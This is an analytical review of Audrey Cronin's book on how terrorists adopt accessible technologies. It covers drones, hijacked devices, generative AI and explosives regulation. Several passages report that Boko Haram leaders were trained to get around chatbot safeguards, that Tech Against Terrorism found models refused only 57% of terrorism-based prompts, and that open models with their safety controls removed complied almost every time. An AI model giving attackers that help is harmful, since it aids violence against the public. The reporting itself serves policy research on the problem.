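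Social media is the book's main example of mobilization. Cronin describes how Islamic State used it to recruit more than 40,000 people worldwide and to frighten the Iraqi soldiers defending Mosul. In the roundtable, Spindel points to one of Cronin's own cases, in which a recruiter reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with a young woman called "Alex", so recruitment was hardly automatic. Spindel adds that most people who post online never find an audience. Cronin sees the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as a consequence of the risks she described, and warned in the roundtable that more such events would follow if American policy did not change. Social media clearly helped to organize that crowd, but her forecast about mobilization was the safest she made because it had already largely come true.

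The book warned that non-state actors would hijack connected devices, including cars. Criminals had already done this with poorly secured cameras and routers. Three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that took over such devices, and in October 2016 others used it to make Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

The more alarming cases since 2019 mostly involve states. Hackers whom American agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a control device at a Pennsylvania water authority in November 2023, and staff had to run the equipment by hand. Chinese state hackers hijacked hundreds of old American routers to hide their access to infrastructure. Among non-state hackers, criminals have done the most damage. In May 2021, a gang using ransomware to extort money caused the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast,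 for several days. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer", but nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyber-attack to a terrorist organisation.

AI may eventually help such groups. Broekaert and Clarke saw Islamic State supporters trying to get cyber-attack code from chatbots, but could not tell whether any had succeeded. They also expect AI to make low-level cybercrime easier for terrorists who need money.

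### Semi-autonomous weapons and generative AI

According to Spindel's summary in the roundtable, Cronin expected violent groups to use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but not "full artificial intelligence". Nearly the opposite has happened. Broekaert and Clarke find no clear evidence that Islamic State has used AI-enabled or fully autonomous weapons, and no terrorist has yet delivered a bomb by self-driving car. JNIM may be using open-source AI to modify its drones, but the evidence is thin. Meanwhile, general-purpose AI that did not exist in 2019 is available to anyone with a phone. The forecast still holds if "full" meant a machine that can do everything a person can, but it did not cover the chatbots that violent groups now use.

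Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, has most of the traits on Cronin's list. It is cheap or free, simple, portable and useful for almost anything, and it can be combined with drones and 3D printers. But access is limited in some countries with serious terrorist violence. Only about 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique were online in 2025. Use of a commercial chatbot is also hard to conceal from the company that runs it, though an open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids that problem because it can run on the user's own computer. AI is also a poor symbol. Islamic State supporters who made a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader argued over whether the technology was permissible, and later blurred the faces in such videos.

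The list is least helpful on effectiveness, which is what the experts disagree about. Sceptics accept that violent groups can get AI and that it saves them time on translation, propaganda and research into targets, but they doubt that it lets the groups do much they could not do before. Most of the information was already online, and building an unconventional weapon takes skill and materials as well as instructions. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons from the 1990s but has never shown a serious capability. Violent groups can use AI to produce more propaganda, but everyone else can now produce more content too, and people's attention is limited.

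Broekaert and Clarke mostly support this view. Since about 2023, Islamic State's supporters have used AI mainly for images, chants, news bulletins and translation, and there is little evidence that this has brought the group more recruits. In June 2025 the magazine of its Afghan branch declared AI a religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the claim. Supporters also discuss explosives and drones, but Broekaert and Clarke found no proof that anyone had used these ideas in an attack, though they note that many foiled plots never become public.

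Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, is more worried. He used to lead Facebook's work against terrorists and now helps run a company that sells safety services to AI firms, a commercial interest he discloses. He argues that armies hesitate to use autonomous weapons because the weapons may hit the wrong target, but many terrorists would accept that risk, so weaker open models are good enough for them. He expects terrorists to attack with autonomous weapons, probably drones, within the next few years. His argument applies Cronin's "good enough to kill" to software, and it is also still a forecast.

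The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study, published by a Cambridge programme in July 2026, in which Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram. They said that both main factions had set up AI units to answer commanders' questions before, during and after attacks. Foreign jihadists came to train selected leaders, including in how to get around safeguards. Interviewees credited AI with more powerful bombs and smaller, better-coordinated units. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and had learned that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

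Juelich did not measure how much AI helped, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Former fighters may also credit AI with what they learned from experience. But units, training and paid subscriptions are far more than a few supporters making pictures, and researchers who watch online channels would have missed all of it.

Lone attackers have used AI too:

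- In January 2025 a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning, according to police. He died, and seven people suffered minor injuries.
- In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser who had discussed violent attacks with ChatGPT. They found no imminent plot.
- In May 2025 a man who had consulted a chatbot bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four people.

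Adam Hadley, who founded the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. WaterISAC quotes him as linking them to at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, says his cases include violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism. The link to these deaths doesn't show that AI caused them. To know what AI added, one would have to know what the attackers would have done without it. In the three cases above, the only people who died were the bombers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs.

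Most of this evidence predates the current models. Broekaert and Clarke report observations up to April 2026, before Juelich's study appeared, and Fishman wrote most of his article in late 2024. The Boko Haram evidence also dates mainly from 2024, according to the security association ASIS. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, but Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. It tested 27 models and judged about a third of their answers useful to an attacker. Open models with their safety controls removed complied almost every time.

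The sceptics' conclusion may therefore be out of date, but nobody has shown that it is. Newer models can provide more information, so a group that gets past their safeguards should gain more than Boko Haram did in 2024. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* takes a middle position, arguing that AI will probably reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by individuals, more than it creates new kinds of terrorism, and that it will also strengthen the states that fight terrorists.

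### Which forecasts held

Cronin was right about small drones, and early. Her forecast of more 3D printing has come true only weakly, because printed guns remain a poor substitute for ordinary ones. Connected devices have been hijacked, but mostly by states and criminals. Terrorists have not used swarms with facial recognition in attacks, but she set no dates, so it is too early to call that forecast or the one about fully autonomous weapons wrong. Generative AI is the hardest to judge because violent groups have clearly adopted it, but it is unknown how many more people they have killed as a result.

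Even attackers who use new devices often kill with older ones. The man who murdered 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the street with smart glasses, but his weapon was a rented truck.

Spindel's main criticism in the roundtable is that the book's focus on jihadists distracts from its more general insights. "I accept that criticism," Cronin replies. She explains that she wrote during the Syrian war and the rise of Islamic State, which until 2019 was the most innovative terrorist group in its use of accessible digital technology. She adds that she organised the book by technology and covered white supremacists and other domestic extremists. Later events have largely supported Spindel's criticism. Colombia's armed groups, Myanmar's resistance, the Halle gunman and the Palm Springs bomber were not jihadists, and a theory about the qualities of a technology would predict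 such variety. But some of the most organised users of drones and AI, in Mali and Nigeria, are still jihadists.

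## What the book asks governments and companies to do

Cronin addresses her advice to democracies, above all the United States. According to Stiles, the book ends with three recommendations. Inventors and companies should work out the risks of their products and explain them to the public and policymakers. Lawmakers should set strict guidelines for industries. Governments should teach people online literacy to make it harder for violent groups to target vulnerable citizens.

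A company earns more as its product spreads, while other people bear most of the harm when someone misuses it. According to Hammes, Cronin therefore wants to threaten companies' profits by regulating them and holding them accountable for informing the public about risks.

In Cronin's theory, violent groups often succeed by finding uses for a technology that nobody expected. A risk assessment written before a product goes on sale will tend to miss those uses, so disclosure would work better if companies also had to keep reporting the misuse they see after the sale.

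The case for education is that terrorists have borrowed the methods of online advertisers. In *Selling Terrorism Online*, an American University podcast, Cronin describes how they pick out susceptible communities and use emotional triggers to draw people in. Someone who recognises these methods should be harder to manipulate. But recruiters need very few successes. Islamic State's 40,000 recruits were fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's people, and lessons that help the average citizen could easily miss such a small group.

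In her 2020 article for the Army War College, Cronin makes more concrete requests, including security standards for internet-connected devices, better privacy standards, legal rights over personal data and protection against wholesale hacking of databases. In the podcast she adds geofencing around any home whose owner wants it and the option to buy appliances that don't connect to the internet. She also wants international rules for AI in weapons, perhaps negotiated like arms control agreements.

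The article also proposes letting people with unusual skills move in and out of the military without harming their careers. Cronin argues that officers who have never worked at a start-up will struggle to spot which commercial inventions matter. Getting a government contract is also so slow and risky that most technology start-ups can't survive the process. She rejects the Russian and Chinese approach of forcing companies to serve military aims. The career proposal is mainly about winning wars, though the same officers might also notice sooner when a new commercial product could be misused, as the quadcopter was.

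The Gelber Prize jury accepted Cronin's case that governments can regulate these dangers "without blocking innovation that enriches lives around the world". Ormsbee, in the Air University Press review, wanted her to add "actionable recommendations". He has a point about the book's three recommendations, at least as Stiles reports them, because they do not specify what the rules would forbid. The device standards are easier to act on, and Britain has adopted part of the idea. Since April 2024 it has barred companies from selling consumer devices that share a default password, the kind of weakness that Mirai exploited.

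### How the dynamite bombings ended

Cronin's historical evidence for regulation is the way the dynamite wave ended. In Hammes's account, regulation reduced the bombings in Europe, while the United States failed to regulate and its bombings continued until it dealt with their social causes. Stiles adds that Cronin considers police and intelligence cooperation, mainly in Europe, essential to ending the wave.

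Some of the laws controlled the supply of explosives, and others punished people who misused them. The UK's *Explosives Act, 1875* named dynamite and covered making, keeping, selling, carrying and importing it. Parliament also set up licences and government inspectors. The later European laws that Jensen lists targeted criminal use.

| Date | Country | Law |
|---|---|---|
| March 1875 | France | Controls on making dynamite |
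| June 1875 | Britain | Licences and inspection |
| April 1883 | Britain | Criminal use of explosives |
| June 1884 | Germany | Criminal use of explosives |
| May 1885 | Austria | Criminal use of explosives |
| May 1886 | Belgium | Criminal use of explosives |
| April 1894 | Switzerland | Criminal use of explosives |
| October 1917 | United States | Federal controls in wartime |
| October 1970 | United States | Permanent federal licensing |

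The 1875 Act did not prevent the Irish-American dynamite campaign, which began six years later, according to The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert*. The campaigners were based in the United States, where British inspectors had no power, and some of them made explosives secretly in Britain. In April 1883 police found an illegal nitroglycerine workshop in Birmingham, and within days Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act 1883.

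The dates partly support Cronin. Jensen places the anarchist bombings that alarmed Europe in the 1890s in France, Belgium, Spain, Portugal and Italy. Of these, only Belgium was among the four countries that had passed laws against criminal use in the 1880s. But France had controlled dynamite production for as long as Britain had and still suffered some of the decade's most notorious attacks. The anarchist Ravachol used dynamite stolen from a quarry, so controls on sale would not have stopped him. Jensen attributes Britain's relative calm to its stable institutions, popular leaders, large trade unions and good detectives.

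The United States legislated mostly against anarchists themselves. Laws of 1903 and 1907 barred them from immigrating and provided for their deportation. Congress first imposed national controls on making and possessing explosives on 6 October 1917, and only for "time of war". According to the US Code, Congress amended the law in December 1941, less than three weeks after Pearl Harbor, and repealed it on 15 October 1970, when permanent licensing replaced it. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1437* links the new criminal penalties to the "bombing outrages" of the late 1960s.

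American anarchist bombings had therefore faded more than 40 years before permanent federal licensing began. This fits the view that something else ended them, but it also means that the dynamite wave could end in a country without such licensing. Licensing did not quickly stop bombings once Congress introduced it either, since the 2,500 that Benda and Doctor cite took place in 1971 and 1972.

The total of 216 American bombings can't settle the comparison with Europe because it doesn't show when bombings rose or fell. Other researchers could try a better test with Cronin's data, plotting each country's bombings by year and comparing them with the dates of its laws.

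Police cooperation has a mixed record. At the first international conference against terrorism, held in Rome in 1898, police officials secretly agreed to exchange more information. Ten states signed a further agreement in St Petersburg in 1904, but Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not join. Jensen can't point to a specific attack that either agreement stopped, but he thinks Italy's own network of police and informers abroad probably prevented some. In 1911, for example, the network helped to catch three anarchists who apparently meant to attack the king.

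Jensen gives more weight to politics, and his best evidence is the contrast between Italy and Spain. After 1900 the Italian statesman Giovanni Giolitti gave workers more room to organise and strike, which offered angry people an alternative to joining a bomb plot. He also refused to pass special laws against anarchists and limited their publicity. Anarchist terrorism almost disappeared as an issue in Italy before the First World War. In Spain, the government passed special laws, police tortured prisoners and unions stayed weak. Anarchists there kept trying to kill the king, and they assassinated a prime minister in 1912.

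This comparison is persuasive about repression, but it can't separate social reform from policing, because Italy improved both at once. Spain was also poorer.

Anarchist violence surged again after the First World War and died down in most countries after the mid-1920s. Jensen credits returning prosperity and stability, but also dictatorships in Russia, Italy and Spain that crushed the anarchists. Meanwhile, communism had replaced anarchism as the great fear. A democracy can't copy most of this, and little of it had to do with access to dynamite.

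### Avant's objections and the "middle way"

In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Avant questions the book's advice because she thinks Cronin implicitly assumes that state power will usually manage violence for the better. She points to American drone strikes that many observers believe violate international law, and to leaders who spread falsehoods on social media. She also warns that narrow interests can capture governments.

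Avant would give companies and civil society a larger role. She mentions the Global Network Initiative, in which companies, academics and campaigners work together against repression and violence online, and Citizen Lab, a Toronto group that reports on technology used to undermine rights. Cronin writes in the book that regulation is not strangulation. Avant agrees, but says this doesn't explain how to regulate without strangling, especially when Cronin admits that policymakers lack technical skill. Bad rules could block useful inventions or push well-meaning people into breaking the law.

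Cronin replies that her subject is violence "from below" and that internet governance would need a different book. She denies treating states as the only actors that govern technology. She points out that the book describes the Pennsylvania National Guard using a Gatling gun against strikers in 1892 and the US government's repression of immigrants in the Palmer Raids of 1919. She wants a "middle way" between repressive state power and the current American habit of leaving technology alone.

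The reply shows that the book doesn't ignore state abuses. It doesn't fully answer Avant, because anyone who asks governments to take on new powers should explain what will prevent their misuse. Governments misused their powers in the dynamite era. Jensen describes how Bismarck in Germany and Francesco Crispi in Italy used fear of terrorism to pass laws that suppressed socialist parties, even though those parties did not support terrorism. In Barcelona, a paid police informer, Joan Rull, planted some of the bombs he was supposed to help find. CSIS sees a similar danger today in governments' use of AI against terrorists, which it says will often put privacy and civil liberties at substantial risk.

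Cronin could have given a better answer to the objection that regulation strangles an industry. Britain licensed dynamite instead of banning it, and Nobel's factory at Ardeer in Scotland grew into one of the largest explosives works in the world, so licensing evidently didn't prevent growth. The example is less reassuring for software, because an explosives factory can handle an inspector's visit more easily than a student writing code can.

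### Drones

Drone rules are mostly meant to make the pilot identifiable. In the United States, owners must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and since March 2024 the aviation regulator has enforced a rule requiring registered drones to broadcast their identity and position. The European Union has similar requirements. These rules help police find a careless hobbyist near an airport, but they are much less effective against an attacker, who can fly an older or home-built drone that broadcasts nothing.

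Geofencing has moved in the opposite direction from Cronin's proposal. In January 2025 DJI stopped automatically blocking flights over restricted places in the United States, and its app now shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss. The company argued that pilots are responsible for where they fly and that authorities can now use the identification signals drones broadcast to enforce the law. A warning is enough for a pilot who strays by mistake, but it won't stop one who enters a restricted area deliberately.

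Export controls have a different gap. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries, is strictest about drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, far more than any quadcopter can do. Since September 2024, China, which makes most consumer drones, has forbidden exports of ordinary civilian models for military or terrorist use. But an exporter who sells to a foreign shop rarely knows who the final buyer will be, and JNIM gets its drones from smugglers.

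### Open-weight AI models

Licensing explosives factories is useful because bombers need a physical supply. Inspectors can count the stock, the government can close a factory, and every explosion uses up some of the supply. An open-weight model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing, use it as often as they like and pass it on, so each user is a potential supplier. Withdrawing the developer's licence would not recall the copies already made. Governments could still press websites to remove the file, and the largest models need expensive computers, but neither obstacle does much to limit the use of a model small enough to run on a laptop.

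The developer's best chance to prevent misuse therefore comes before release. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, keep the model file private and sell access through a service it can monitor, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

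The removal was worthwhile, as it doubled the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model's failure rate was 67%, so general progress added far more hacking ability than Moonshot removed. Other people can also train an open model on the missing material, although this takes more work than removing its refusals.

None of the three main proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI had become law by 4 December 2026, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill is the closest to a factory licence because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is closer to Cronin's idea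 of threatening profits because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

California has turned a version of her disclosure proposal into law. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would barely affect the profits of a company that earns billions. American approval rules would not stop a company like Moonshot from publishing a model in China that people in the United States could download.
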